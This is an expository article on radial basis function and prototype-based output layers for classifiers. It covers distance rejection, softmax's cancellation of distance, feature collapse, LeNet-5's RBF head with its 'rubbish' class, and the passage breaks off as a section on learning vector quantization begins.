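# Radial basis function output layers and learned class prototypes for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

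## Measuring how far an input lies from the known classes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into animal species or scans of handwriting into digits. Most classifiers return one of those classes for every input, even one that belongs to none of them, so an animal classifier given a picture of a house number still returns an animal.

A classifier can detect unfamiliar inputs by storing a point for each class and measuring how far a new input lies from those points. If the input is close to one of them, the classifier returns that class, and otherwise it rejects the input. Engineers built radial basis function networks this way in the late 1980s, and the digit-reading network LeNet-5 had an output layer of this type in 1998. After long neglect, *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort,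 Smith et al., 2020) revived the method as deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) places DUQ and its close relatives in the top tier of its own grading for detecting unfamiliar inputs with little computation.

### Features, heads and class points

A deep classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $f(x)$, a list of numbers that may run to several hundred. The output head turns that vector into one score per class. Almost all modern deep classifiers use a linear head, as Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, observe. A linear head holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each class $k$ and computes the score $z_k = w_k \cdot f + b_k$. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by the total:

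$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive and sum to one, so people read them as probabilities.

A distance head stores points instead. The simplest version is the nearest-centroid rule, which Bendale and Boult use as their starting point in *Towards Open World Recognition*. The rule averages the features of each class's training examples, then assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. It is appealing partly because adding a class requires only one more average. A "centroid" is a class point computed as a mean or moving average of features. A "prototype" is a class point learned during training, and an "anchor" is one that the designer sets beforehand and keeps fixed.

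To turn a distance into a score between 0 and 1, one can use the Gaussian kernel, the commonest radial basis function:

$$K_k(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|f(x)-c_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $c_k$ is the class point and $\sigma$, the length scale, sets how fast the score falls with distance. With $\sigma = 1$, an input on the class point scores 1, an input one unit away scores 0.61, and an input three units away scores 0.01. With $\sigma = 3$, the input three units away would score 0.61, so whether an input counts as far from the class depends on $\sigma$.

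### Two reasons to refuse

Ambiguity rejection means refusing an input that fits several known classes about equally well, like a scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8. Distance rejection means refusing an input because it fits no known class. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call this novelty rejection in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They point out that more training data will not separate two classes that truly overlap. Novel inputs come from broken sensors, gradual change in the world, deliberate attack, or situations that nobody recorded.

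A paper about car exhausts has both rules in a compact form. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, wanted to tell a fresh catalytic converter from a worn one, and had training data from one reference converter of each sort. Their ambiguity rule, which they credit to C. K. Chow, refuses an input when

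$$\max_k P(k \mid x) < 1 - C_r$$

where $P(k \mid x)$ is the probability of class $k$ given the input and $C_r$ is the cost of refusing. They set $C_r = 0.3$, so a label needed a probability of at least 0.7. Their distance rule refuses an input when $p(x) < C_D$, where $p(x)$ is the density of all the known data at $x$ and $C_D$ is a second threshold.

The half-worn converter shows why Boatas and colleagues needed both. The probabilities $P(k \mid x)$ add up to 100% across the known classes, which leaves no probability for an unknown class. A converter in an unrecorded state can therefore get a high probability of being fresh even though its measurements fall where there is hardly any training data. Boatas and colleagues say that the ambiguity rule cannot detect unknown classes.

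Much of the literature calls uncertainty "aleatoric" if it comes from noise in the data and "epistemic" if more data could reduce it. These terms correspond only roughly to ambiguity and distance. A model too simple for its task also produces ambiguous regions, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on the choice of model and features.

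### Out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition

Researchers have tested distance rejection under two names, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In open-set recognition, they usually hide some of the classes in a single dataset. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of handwritten digits, with six digits as known classes and the other four as unknowns. In OOD detection, they train the classifier on one dataset and take the unfamiliar inputs from another. For example, they train it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then test it on the house numbers of SVHN. In both tasks, the classifier must still label the known classes correctly.

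Researchers disagree about how much open-set recognition differs from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Yang and colleagues hold that both communities work on detecting new classes but have different benchmark habits. They add that open-set researchers discourage training on extra data, which OOD researchers often allow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), another survey, separates the terms, using open-set recognition for new classes within the same domain and OOD detection for any foreign input. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), Miyai, Yang and colleagues argue that the boundary has effectively disappeared, because researchers working on models that join images and text now build OOD tests by splitting the classes of one dataset.

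The difficulty of a test matters more than its name when interpreting results. A digit left out of training is hard to reject because it shares pen strokes with the known digits. Rejecting a house number is easier when the known classes are things like frogs, since the images have little in common. A good score on the easier test is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on the harder one.

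### Thresholds and AUROC

Each method uses a score $s(x)$ that is larger for less familiar inputs, such as the distance to the nearest class point, and rejects inputs whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Suppose four inputs from known classes lie at distances 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.6 from their nearest class points, and four unknown inputs lie at 1.2, 2.0, 3.1 and 4.0. A threshold of 1.0 rejects all four unknowns but also two knowns. A threshold of 1.8 accepts one unknown and rejects one known, while a threshold of 3.0 accepts all the knowns but also two unknowns. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, because their distances overlap.

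AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of unknowns caught against the share of knowns wrongly rejected as the threshold $\tau$ varies. The area is the probability that a random unknown gets a higher score than a random known, with ties counting one half, so it is 0.5 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual estimate, which is the fraction of test pairs that the score puts in the right order. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The unknown at 1.2 scores higher than two knowns, the one at 2.0 scores higher than three, and the other two score higher than all four, so 13 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.81.

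AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so the distance, its square, and one minus the kernel value all have the same AUROC if the classes share one $\sigma$. AUROC also does not reflect how rare unknowns are, a weakness that *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) raises. If one input in a thousand is unknown, a classifier whose threshold catches 95% of unknowns and rejects 5% of knowns will reject more than fifty knowns for each unknown it catches. Some papers therefore also report the error at a fixed operating point, often the share of unknowns the classifier accepts when it accepts 95% of knowns.

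*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that no score gives a better trade-off between rejecting known inputs and accepting unknown ones than the likelihood ratio, which is the density of unknown inputs at $x$ divided by the density of known inputs there. But nobody deploying a classifier knows the density of unknown inputs. If they were spread evenly over the space, the ratio would depend only on the known density, and rejecting inputs where that density is low would be optimal. Distance rejection relies on roughly this assumption, so it works well when unknown inputs fall in empty regions and poorly when they fall close to the known classes.

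### How softmax cancels the distance

It would seem natural to combine the two heads: measure distances to the class points, then pass them through a softmax to get probabilities. This throws away the very quantity that distance rejection needs. The algebra is short, and *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) sets it out for class points computed as means. Take a softmax over the scores $-\|f-c_k\|^2/2\sigma^2$ and expand the square:

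$$\|f-c_k\|^2 = \|f\|^2 - 2\,c_k\cdot f + \|c_k\|^2$$

The term $\|f\|^2$ does not depend on the class. After exponentiation it becomes a factor $e^{-\|f\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. What remains is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\left(w_k\cdot f + b_k\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(w_j\cdot f + b_j\right)}, \qquad w_k = \frac{c_k}{\sigma^2}, \quad b_k = -\frac{\|c_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

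This is an ordinary linear softmax head, except that its biases are tied to its weights. *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) credits this tying with making the classifier more robust when some classes have far more examples than others. It helps the classifier choose between known classes but does not restore the missing distance.

For example, with a single feature $f$, class points at −1 and +1, and $\sigma = 1$, the softmax probability of the +1 class is $1/(1+e^{-2f})$.

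| Feature $f$ | Squared distances to −1 and +1 | Kernel values for −1 and +1 | Softmax for +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.61 and 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 and 0 | 0.14 and 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 9 and 1 | 0.01 and 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 121 and 81 | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.999999998 |

At $f = 10$ the input is nine units from the nearest class point. The softmax still gives that class nearly all the probability, because it depends only on the difference between the squared distances, 81 and 121. The larger kernel value is about $10^{-18}$. A rule that rejects every input whose top softmax probability is below 0.9 would reject $f = 1$, which lies exactly on its class point, and accept $f = 10$. Habib Zadeh and colleagues plotted the same pattern for a small network with three classes in the plane. With a softmax threshold of 0.9, the network rejected inputs near the borders between classes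 and gave high-confidence predictions across large regions that held no data.

The largest kernel value does not measure how ambiguous an input is between classes. It is 0.61 at both $f = 0$ and $f = 2$, although the first input is tied between two classes and the second is not ambiguous. Rejecting ambiguous inputs as well as distant ones therefore requires more than the largest kernel value.

Changing the distance does not solve the problem. The exact cancellation is specific to squared distance with one shared $\sigma$, and *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) uses plain distance partly to avoid the equivalence with a linear model. In the example above, plain distances of 11 and 9 give a softmax of 0.88 at $f = 10$. That is less absurd than near-certainty, but plain distances of 2 and 0 at $f = 1$ also give 0.88, so the output is still the same at the class point and nine units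 beyond it. The normalisation causes the problem. Bendale and Boult make the general objection that dividing by a total over the known classes assumes there are no other classes.

Softmax confidence may still be useful on real images, since many unfamiliar inputs may land between classes, where confidence is low, rather than far beyond a class point. A theorem about ReLU networks shows that confidence grows in a similar way for inputs far enough from the training data, but experiments are needed to determine how often this happens with the unfamiliar inputs found in practice.

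### Feature collapse

Bendale and Boult proved that if a score is a sum of decreasing functions of distance to known data, some threshold reduces open space risk to zero. Open space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies far from any known example. They caution that at that threshold the classifier may accept hardly any new inputs, even good ones. The proof allows a linear transformation of the features, but a deep feature extractor is not linear, and it can place an input utterly unlike the training data next to a class point.

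Van Amersfoort and colleagues gave the name feature collapse to this effect, in which the extractor maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. A later paper, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), illustrates it with two round clouds of dots on a plane, one per class, and a star in an empty part of the plane. An unconstrained network learns to separate the clouds, and in doing so squashes the plane almost into a line. The clouds stay apart on the line, so the network still classifies them correctly, but the star lands on top of one of them. Any head that measures distance after the squashing will treat the star as a typical member of that class, whatever kernel, length scale or threshold it uses.

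Habib Zadeh and colleagues noticed this possibility in 2018 and thought it uncommon. Accuracy does not reveal it, so it is hard to tell from the usual figures how common it is. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two networks on a toy problem of two interlocking crescents. Both reach about 99% accuracy, although one has collapsed features. In the 2021 paper's tests on real images, one method with a distance-sensitive output reached 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC against house numbers was 0.498, which is chance level. With an extractor that roughly preserved distances, the same method reached an AUROC of 0.959. The two extractors also differed in architecture, so the distance constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

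Collapse can happen in ordinary training, which gives the extractor no reason to keep information that does not help with the labels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with two input measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that both normally stay within a few units of zero, and a label that depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$. If the extractor simply passes on $x_1$, the input (1, 1000) produces a feature of 1, which is exactly the +1 class point in the one-dimensional example above and has a kernel value of 1. This is a mistake if $x_2$ is a medical reading, where a value of 1000 should lead to rejection, but not if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet, and the training data look the same in both cases.

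## Radial basis function networks and LeNet-5, 1988 to 2003

Mathematicians first used radial basis functions to fit smooth surfaces through scattered points. In *Radial Basis Functions, Multi-Variable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, Broomhead and Lowe (1988) turned that technique into a neural network. They concluded that a network interpolates between its training examples.

### From interpolation to a network

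Suppose there are $m$ data points $x_i$, each with a known value $v_i$, and we want a function $s$ that passes through all of them. Broomhead and Lowe add up one bump per data point:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_j\, \phi(\|x - c_j\|)$$

The centres $c_j$ are the data points, $\phi$ is a function of distance such as a Gaussian, and the $\lambda_j$ are weights. Requiring $s(x_i) = v_i$ at every point gives $m$ linear equations in $m$ unknowns, $A\lambda = v$, with $A_{ij} = \phi(\|x_i - c_j\|)$. The mathematician Charles Micchelli had proved that for many choices of $\phi$ the matrix $A$ has an inverse whenever the data points are distinct, so the weights are $A^{-1}v$.

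A surface that passes through every data point also passes through every measurement error. Broomhead and Lowe therefore use fewer centres than data points. The equations then usually have no exact solution, and they take the weights with the smallest squared error, which a standard matrix operation (the pseudo-inverse) delivers in one calculation. They also allow a constant offset. A classifier needs one such sum per class $k$:

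$$s_k(x) = \lambda_{0k} + \sum_j \lambda_{jk}\, h_j(x), \qquad h_j(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-c_j\|^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

The training target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The sum describes a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit $h_j$ responds to inputs inside a ball of width $\sigma_j$ around its centre, whereas hidden units in ordinary networks of the period responded to everything on one side of a plane. Balls make it easy to represent a class that occupies several separate regions, which Broomhead and Lowe count as an advantage.

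The bigger attraction was how the networks could be trained. Back-propagation, the usual method, adjusts all the weights in many small downhill steps and can settle in a poor local minimum. If the centres and widths stay fixed, the squared error is a quadratic function of the output weights, and least squares finds its global minimum. The centres have to be chosen first, and Moody and Darken (1989) placed them by clustering. Virtual Labs' *Radial Basis Function and Application* names Moody and Darken, alongside Broomhead and Lowe, as the first to design neural networks with these functions.

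The standard method trains a radial basis function network in two stages. The first stage finds the centres with the k-means algorithm, which starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each training example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats these last two steps until the centres stop moving. The designer sets the widths, often from the spacing between neighbouring centres. The second stage fits the output weights by least squares.

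Exclusive-or, one of Broomhead and Lowe's worked problems, is small enough to solve by hand. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) should give 1, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) should give 0, and no straight line separates the two pairs. A network can solve it with one unit centred at (0, 1) and another at (1, 0), each with activation $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the input to the unit's centre. The two activations add up to 1.14 at either centre and 0.74 at the other two inputs. Least squares then fits all four targets exactly, with a weight of 2.50 on each unit and an offset of −1.84.

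For the input (50, 50), both activations are almost zero, so the output is −1.84, the offset. The offset comes from fitting the four corners and doesn't measure how unfamiliar the input is. With a different arrangement of the data, it could have been near 1, and the network would then have given a confident "yes" everywhere it had no data. To reject inputs by distance in a classical RBF network, the test should use the hidden activations, before the linear layer combines them.

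### The cost of measuring distance in raw inputs

If each unit covers a tenth of the range of each measurement, covering $n$ measurements takes $10^n$ units. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 measurements, so covering the whole space would take $10^{784}$ units, which is impossible. Clustering helps because it puts centres only where there are data, and images of digits fill a tiny part of the space of all images.

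Pixel distance is a poor measure of how alike two images look. Take a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, with ink as 1 and paper as 0. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels change from 1 to 0 and 20 others change from 0 to 1, so the squared distance from the original is 40. The squared distance from the original to a blank page is only 20. A classifier that relies on pixel distance therefore needs separate centres for each position, slant and thickness of the same digit.

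Irrelevant measurements cause a similar problem. In a textbook chapter on learning from stored examples, Mitchell warns that if only a few attributes matter, the examples that are truly most similar may lie far apart. For instance, suppose two classes differ by 4 units on one relevant measurement, which contributes 16 to the squared distance. If there are also 100 irrelevant measurements, each with a variance of 1, they add about 200 to the squared distance between any two examples. That amount varies between pairs with a standard deviation of about 28, which is larger than the 16 from the relevant measurement.

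LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, compared a classical RBF network with many other classifiers on MNIST. They had assembled this set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images from digits handwritten by census employees and high-school students. The network had 1000 Gaussian units in ten groups of 100, one group for each digit. They ran k-means separately on each digit's examples and solved for the output weights with a regularised pseudo-inverse.

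| Classifier | Test error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on pixels | 12% |
| Nearest neighbours among the 60,000 training images | 5.0% |
| RBF network with 1000 centres | 3.6% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |

The RBF network made fewer errors than a search through the whole training set while storing a sixtieth as many images. But its centres alone contain 784,000 numbers, whereas LeNet-5 has about 60,000 trainable parameters and makes roughly a quarter as many errors. LeNet-5 also computes distances, but it does so after a learned feature extractor has dealt with the shifts and slants.

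Raw inputs had one advantage for rejection because a classical RBF network has no learned feature extractor. Feature collapse therefore cannot occur, and an image far from every centre in pixel space stays far. However, valid digits are often far from every centre too.

### Dividing by the total

Some versions of the network divide each hidden activation by the sum of all of them:

$$\tilde h_j(x) = \frac{h_j(x)}{\sum_i h_i(x)}$$

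In a gap between centres, all the activations may be low, so the unnormalised output moves towards the offset. Dividing each activation by the sum of all the activations prevents this, because the resulting shares always add up to 1 and the output is a weighted average of the $\lambda_{jk}$.

Normalisation also removes distance rejection. With equal widths, this is the same cancellation that affects a softmax over squared distances. With unequal widths, the widest unit dominates far from the data, even when another unit's centre is nearer. For example, suppose a unit of width 2 is centred at −1 and a unit of width 1 at +1. An input at 10 is 9 away from the narrow unit, whose activation is $e^{-40.5}$, and 11 away from the wide unit, whose activation is $e^{-15.1}$. After division, the wide unit has nearly all of the total activation.

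The classifier can fix this with no extra computation by keeping the sum of the unit activations, which it already calculates for the division. If the sum is tiny, no unit responds strongly to the input, and the classifier can reject it.

### Rejection by lack of data

In *Local Learning Algorithms*, Bottou and Vapnik (1992) studied classifiers that base each decision on the training examples near the input. According to Habib Zadeh and colleagues, Bottou and Vapnik used the term "rejection by lack of data" for such a classifier's ability to reject an input with no training examples nearby. They thus stated distance rejection as a goal about six years before LeNet-5.

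Local methods can reject unfamiliar inputs because they can detect when no training examples are nearby. A single straight boundary is positioned using examples from all over the space and extends to infinity, so its output at a remote point does not depend on whether any data was collected there. Local methods differ in how they handle distance. The nearest-neighbour rule always finds a neighbour, however distant, so its user has to check the distance separately. A Gaussian unit's output automatically falls towards zero as the input moves away from the unit's centre.

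Bottou and Vapnik's analysis suggested that neither RBF networks nor nearest neighbours struck the best balance between locality and capacity, where capacity means how rich a set of rules a classifier can fit. They tuned both in a simple local algorithm for reading printed or written characters, and they report significant improvements in both error rate and rejection.

### The output layer of LeNet-5

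LeNet-5 takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Six layers of convolutions, local averages and weighted sums turn it into 84 features, and the seventh layer is the output head. It has ten units, one per digit, and each computes a squared Euclidean distance:

$$y_k = \sum_{j=1}^{84} (f_j - w_{kj})^2$$

The output $y_k$ has no exponential, so a smaller value means a better match, and the network predicts the digit with the smallest $y_k$. LeCun and colleagues interpret $y_k$ as a penalty and note that, up to a constant, it is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density centred on $w_k$, which relates it to the kernel of the classical network.

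The number 84 comes from the class points $w_k$. LeCun and colleagues drew a stylised picture of each character on a grid 7 pixels wide and 12 high and used +1 and −1 for the two colours, which gave 84 numbers per class. These points are anchors, fixed by hand before training. Training pushes the features of every image of a 3 towards the same drawing of a 3.

Two such codes that differ in $h$ pixels are $4h$ apart in squared distance, because each differing pixel contributes $2^2$. A pair of random codes would differ in about 42 pixels and so be about 168 apart. A feature vector of all zeros, which the head receives when no feature responds either way, is at a squared distance of exactly 84 from every code. It is equally far from all ten classes, and that distance is large, so both ambiguity rejection and distance rejection would catch it.

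All the codes also have the same squared length, 84, so the biases in the equivalent linear head are equal and the nearest code is the one with the largest $w_k \cdot f$. LeNet-5 with fixed codes therefore chooses a digit as a linear head with fixed weights would. The distance also gives the size of the winning penalty, which has no equivalent in a linear head.

Each feature is the output of a scaled hyperbolic tangent, $f_j = A \tanh(S a_j)$, where $a_j$ is the weighted sum entering the unit, $S$ sets the slope and the amplitude $A$ is 1.7159. This amplitude keeps the gradients from vanishing near the targets of ±1. With an amplitude of 1, a feature could reach its target only with an infinite input, and the curve would flatten as it approached the target until training stalled. With an amplitude of 1.7159, a feature at ±1 still has 66% of the maximum slope, though at 1.7 it would have under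 2%. LeCun and colleagues point out that the curve also bends most at ±1.

This choice also limits the distance. Every feature lies between −1.7159 and 1.7159, so no image can score more than about 620 against any code. That leaves ample room for a rejection threshold, but unlike on the unbounded line, an input cannot be arbitrarily far from the class points.

### Why they chose radial units

LeCun and colleagues give several reasons for this output layer, and they say most about how it helps with characters that look alike. They admit that drawing the codes as small pictures of the characters is not particularly useful for recognizing isolated digits. They designed the codes for the full printable character set, where capital O, small o and zero look alike, as do small l, the digit 1 and square brackets. Characters that look alike have similar codes, so an ambiguous mark receives similar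 penalties for all its plausible readings, and a later program can use linguistic context to choose among them.

They also objected to the usual alternative, which gives each class an output unit that should be on for that class and off for all others. In their experience, such codes work badly with more than a few dozen classes, because every unit has to stay off nearly all the time, which is hard to achieve with sigmoid units.

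The remaining reason for using radial units is to reject inputs that are not characters. A program that reads an amount on a cheque must first cut the line of handwriting into characters, and it does so by trying many possible cuts. Most of the resulting pieces are not characters, but some resemble them. The right half of a 4 can look like a 1, and so can a stray mark enlarged to standard size. The classifier should therefore reject many of the pieces it receives. LeCun and colleagues argue that radial units suit this job better than sigmoids because they respond only within a "well-circumscribed region" of feature space, and atypical patterns are more likely to fall outside it.

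"More likely" is a fair way to put it, since feature collapse could still put half a 4 right next to a class point.

The paper's rejection experiment also leaves open whether the classifiers can reject unfamiliar inputs. For several classifiers, LeCun and colleagues measured what share of the MNIST test images had to be rejected to bring the error on the rest down to 0.5%. They rejected images when the scores of the two best classes were too close, which is a test of ambiguity, and every test image was a digit. A classifier could therefore do very well in this experiment and still accept an unfamiliar input such as half a 4.

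LeNet-4, a slightly smaller relative of LeNet-5, had an error of 1.1%. LeCun and colleagues replaced its last layer with a nearest-neighbour rule, and separately with Bottou and Vapnik's method, which fits a new linear classifier around each test image. Neither change reduced the error, but both improved rejection, so the choice of last layer can affect rejection even where it makes no difference to accuracy. A combination of three LeNet-4 networks was best at rejection and also had the lowest error.

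### Squared error and the collapse of the codes

LeCun and colleagues describe two losses for training LeNet-5. The simpler one is the average penalty of the correct class over the $P$ training images:

$$E_1 = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} y_{D_p}(x_p)$$

Here $D_p$ is the correct digit for image $x_p$. Minimising $E_1$ pulls the features of each image towards the code of its digit. This works when the codes are fixed and distinct, because the extractor can then reach zero loss only by producing different features for different digits.

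If the codes are free to move, $E_1$ can reach zero much more easily, because all ten codes can become the same vector and the extractor can output that vector for every image. Every penalty is then zero, but the network has learned nothing. The gradients lead to this solution because they move the features and their code towards each other, and no term in $E_1$ pushes two codes apart.

Fixing the codes removes this solution but leaves a milder version of the problem. In discussing training on whole strings of characters, LeCun and colleagues describe a flat spot in the loss where the network gives the same output for every input. It is a saddle point, so the loss can still decrease from there, but it attracts the network from almost all directions and gradient descent has great difficulty leaving it. They add that letting the widths of the radial units adapt causes another kind of collapse.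 If the penalty is $\|f-w_k\|^2/2\sigma^2$ and nothing else restrains $\sigma$, a very large $\sigma$ brings the penalty close to zero for any image.

### The loss with a "rubbish" class

The other loss adds competition between the classes:

$$E_2 = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left[\,y_{D_p}(x_p) + \log\left(e^{-j} + \sum_i e^{-y_i(x_p)}\right)\right]$$

The first term lowers the penalty of the correct class, as before. The logarithm raises the penalties of the wrong classes, most strongly the lowest ones. Total collapse is no longer a minimum, because $E_2$ is at least $\log 10$, about 2.3 per image, when all ten codes coincide and the features are constant, whereas well-separated codes bring it close to zero.

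The positive constant $j$ is the interesting part. $E_2$ is the negative logarithm of the following probability for the correct class:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{-y_k}}{e^{-j} + \sum_i e^{-y_i}}$$

This looks like a softmax over distances with one extra term in the denominator. LeCun and colleagues interpret the extra term as a background class, which they call "rubbish", with probability

$$p_{\text{rubbish}} = \frac{e^{-j}}{e^{-j} + \sum_i e^{-y_i}}$$

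That one constant rescues the distance, because the factor that cancels in a plain softmax is missing from $e^{-j}$. To see the effect, take one feature $f$, class points at −1 and +1, and $j = 5$:

| Feature $f$ | Squared distance to +1 | Plain softmax for +1 | $E_2$ probability for +1 | "Rubbish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
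| 3 | 4 | 0.99999 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.9999999 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 81 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | nearly 1 |

The two formulas agree near the class points but give completely different results beyond $f = 3$. When only class $k$ is nearby, the changeover from that class to "rubbish" comes where $y_k = j$, so $j$ is the squared radius of the region assigned to the class. At $f = 0$, the table correctly shows a tie between the two known classes, with 0.50 for each and almost nothing for "rubbish".

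LeCun and colleagues introduce $j$ for a more modest purpose, to stop the loss from further raising the penalties of wrong classes when those penalties are already large. Every training image in the formula has a digit as its correct class, so training only pushes the rubbish probability down. The rule that inputs far from every prototype are rubbish comes entirely from the shape of the formula, and the extractor is never trained to map non-digits to those distant regions.

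There is a further weakness in how tightly $E_2$ gathers the features. Its gradient with respect to the features is

$$2\left(p_{\text{rubbish}}\, f + \sum_i p_i w_i - w_{D_p}\right)$$

Once the correct class has a probability near 1, this is close to zero wherever the features lie within the radius, so $E_2$ does little to pull them closer to their code. The squared error $E_1$ keeps pulling them closer until they match it. $E_2$ therefore suits accuracy but leaves the clusters looser than is ideal for a distance threshold.

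### How softmax replaced the radial head

NCR used LeNet-5 commercially in its cheque-reading systems, but few other networks copied its output layer. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt set out to show that simple methods could produce good results. Their network had two convolutional layers, 100 hidden units and ten outputs. They left out momentum, weight decay, the averaging layers and several other refinements, and trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Habib Zadeh and colleagues identify this as the point where a softmax output replaced LeNet-5's radial one.

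| Network | Loss | Distortion of training images | MNIST error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | squared error | affine | 0.8% |
| Simple convolutional network | cross-entropy | affine | 0.6% |
| Simple convolutional network | cross-entropy | elastic | 0.4% |
| Two-layer network, no convolutions | squared error | elastic | 0.9% |
| Two-layer network, no convolutions | cross-entropy | elastic | 0.7% |

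Affine distortions create additional training images by shifting, stretching and slanting the originals. Elastic distortions, which Simard and colleagues introduced, also warp the strokes as an unsteady hand would. With affine distortions, the new network made about 60 mistakes in 10,000 images, compared with 82 for LeNet-5.

Those 22 extra mistakes are weak evidence against the radial units, because the two networks also differ in architecture, loss, amount of computation and the details of the distortions, and nobody swapped one head for the other while changing nothing else. Simard and colleagues mention hardware about 30 times faster, which let them train for hundreds of passes through the data where LeCun and colleagues had used 20. The closest to a fair comparison is the pair of two-layer networks, where cross-entropy reduced the error from 0.9% to 0.7%. That is evidence about the loss,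 and LeNet-5's own $E_2$ is already a kind of cross-entropy. Simard and colleagues also observed that cross-entropy trained faster than squared error.

There were few reasons against the change, so even a weak case for it could have been enough. MNIST contains only digits, so a classifier's score on it did not fall if it could no longer recognise a non-digit. Neural networks were also out of favour, so hardly anyone was around to object. Simard and colleagues recall that in 2000 the organisers of the field's main conference found that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

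### What later authors blamed

Explanations for why radial output layers disappeared came much later, from researchers who wanted to revive them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute the disappearance to saturating gradients and unstable centroids. Habib Zadeh and colleagues describe a widespread belief that such networks suffer from vanishing gradients, and say that softmax let users avoid the many tricks LeNet-5 needed.

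The complaint about gradients applies to only some radial output layers. One is a Gaussian output $K = e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the class point, trained towards 1 by minimising $(1-K)^2$. The gradient with respect to the features has size $2(1-K)Kd$, which is 0.48 at a distance of 1, 0.07 at 3, and about 0.0000002 at 6. The examples farthest from their class point therefore get almost no correction, and there may be a great many of them at the start of training.

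LeNet-5's output units do not have this problem because they return $d^2$ without an exponential. The gradient of $d^2$ has size $2d$, so under $E_1$ an example that is further away produces a larger gradient. Any saturation must come from the hyperbolic tangent units in the earlier layers, where Habib Zadeh and colleagues locate it. The amplitude of 1.7159 was meant to prevent that saturation, a precaution that networks without saturating units would not need.

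The instability of the class codes is harder to dismiss. Fixed codes avoid it, but someone has to choose them. If the codes move during training, they can all converge to the same point under $E_1$, and even under $E_2$ each code is adjusted toward features that are themselves being adjusted toward the code. For this reason, van Amersfoort and colleagues later replaced the learned codes with slow moving averages.

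Habib Zadeh and colleagues add that the tricks were tuned to MNIST, which made the network hard to reuse on other data. Part of this criticism clearly applies to the codes, because a 3 is easy to draw on a grid of 7 by 12 pixels but there is no obvious drawing for "frog" or "truck". The drawings were not essential, since LeCun and colleagues had noted that random codes of +1 and −1 or error-correcting codes were also possible. But a softmax head needs no codes, so anyone starting on a new dataset only had to set the number of outputs before training.

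## Learning vector quantization and its reject options, 1986 to 2022

LeNet-5's simpler loss only pulled features and class codes together, so the codes could all have merged into one point if they had been free to move. Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which the Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen had introduced in 1986, places one or more prototypes per class among the training data and gives a new input the label of the nearest prototype. Its training pulls prototypes toward examples of their own class and also pushes them away from examples of other classes.

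### Attraction and repulsion

The original version, LVQ1, takes the training examples one at a time. For each example $x$ it finds the nearest prototype $w$ and moves only that one:

$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases} w + \alpha\,(x-w) & \text{if } w \text{ has the right label} \\ w - \alpha\,(x-w) & \text{if } w \text{ has the wrong label} \end{cases}$$

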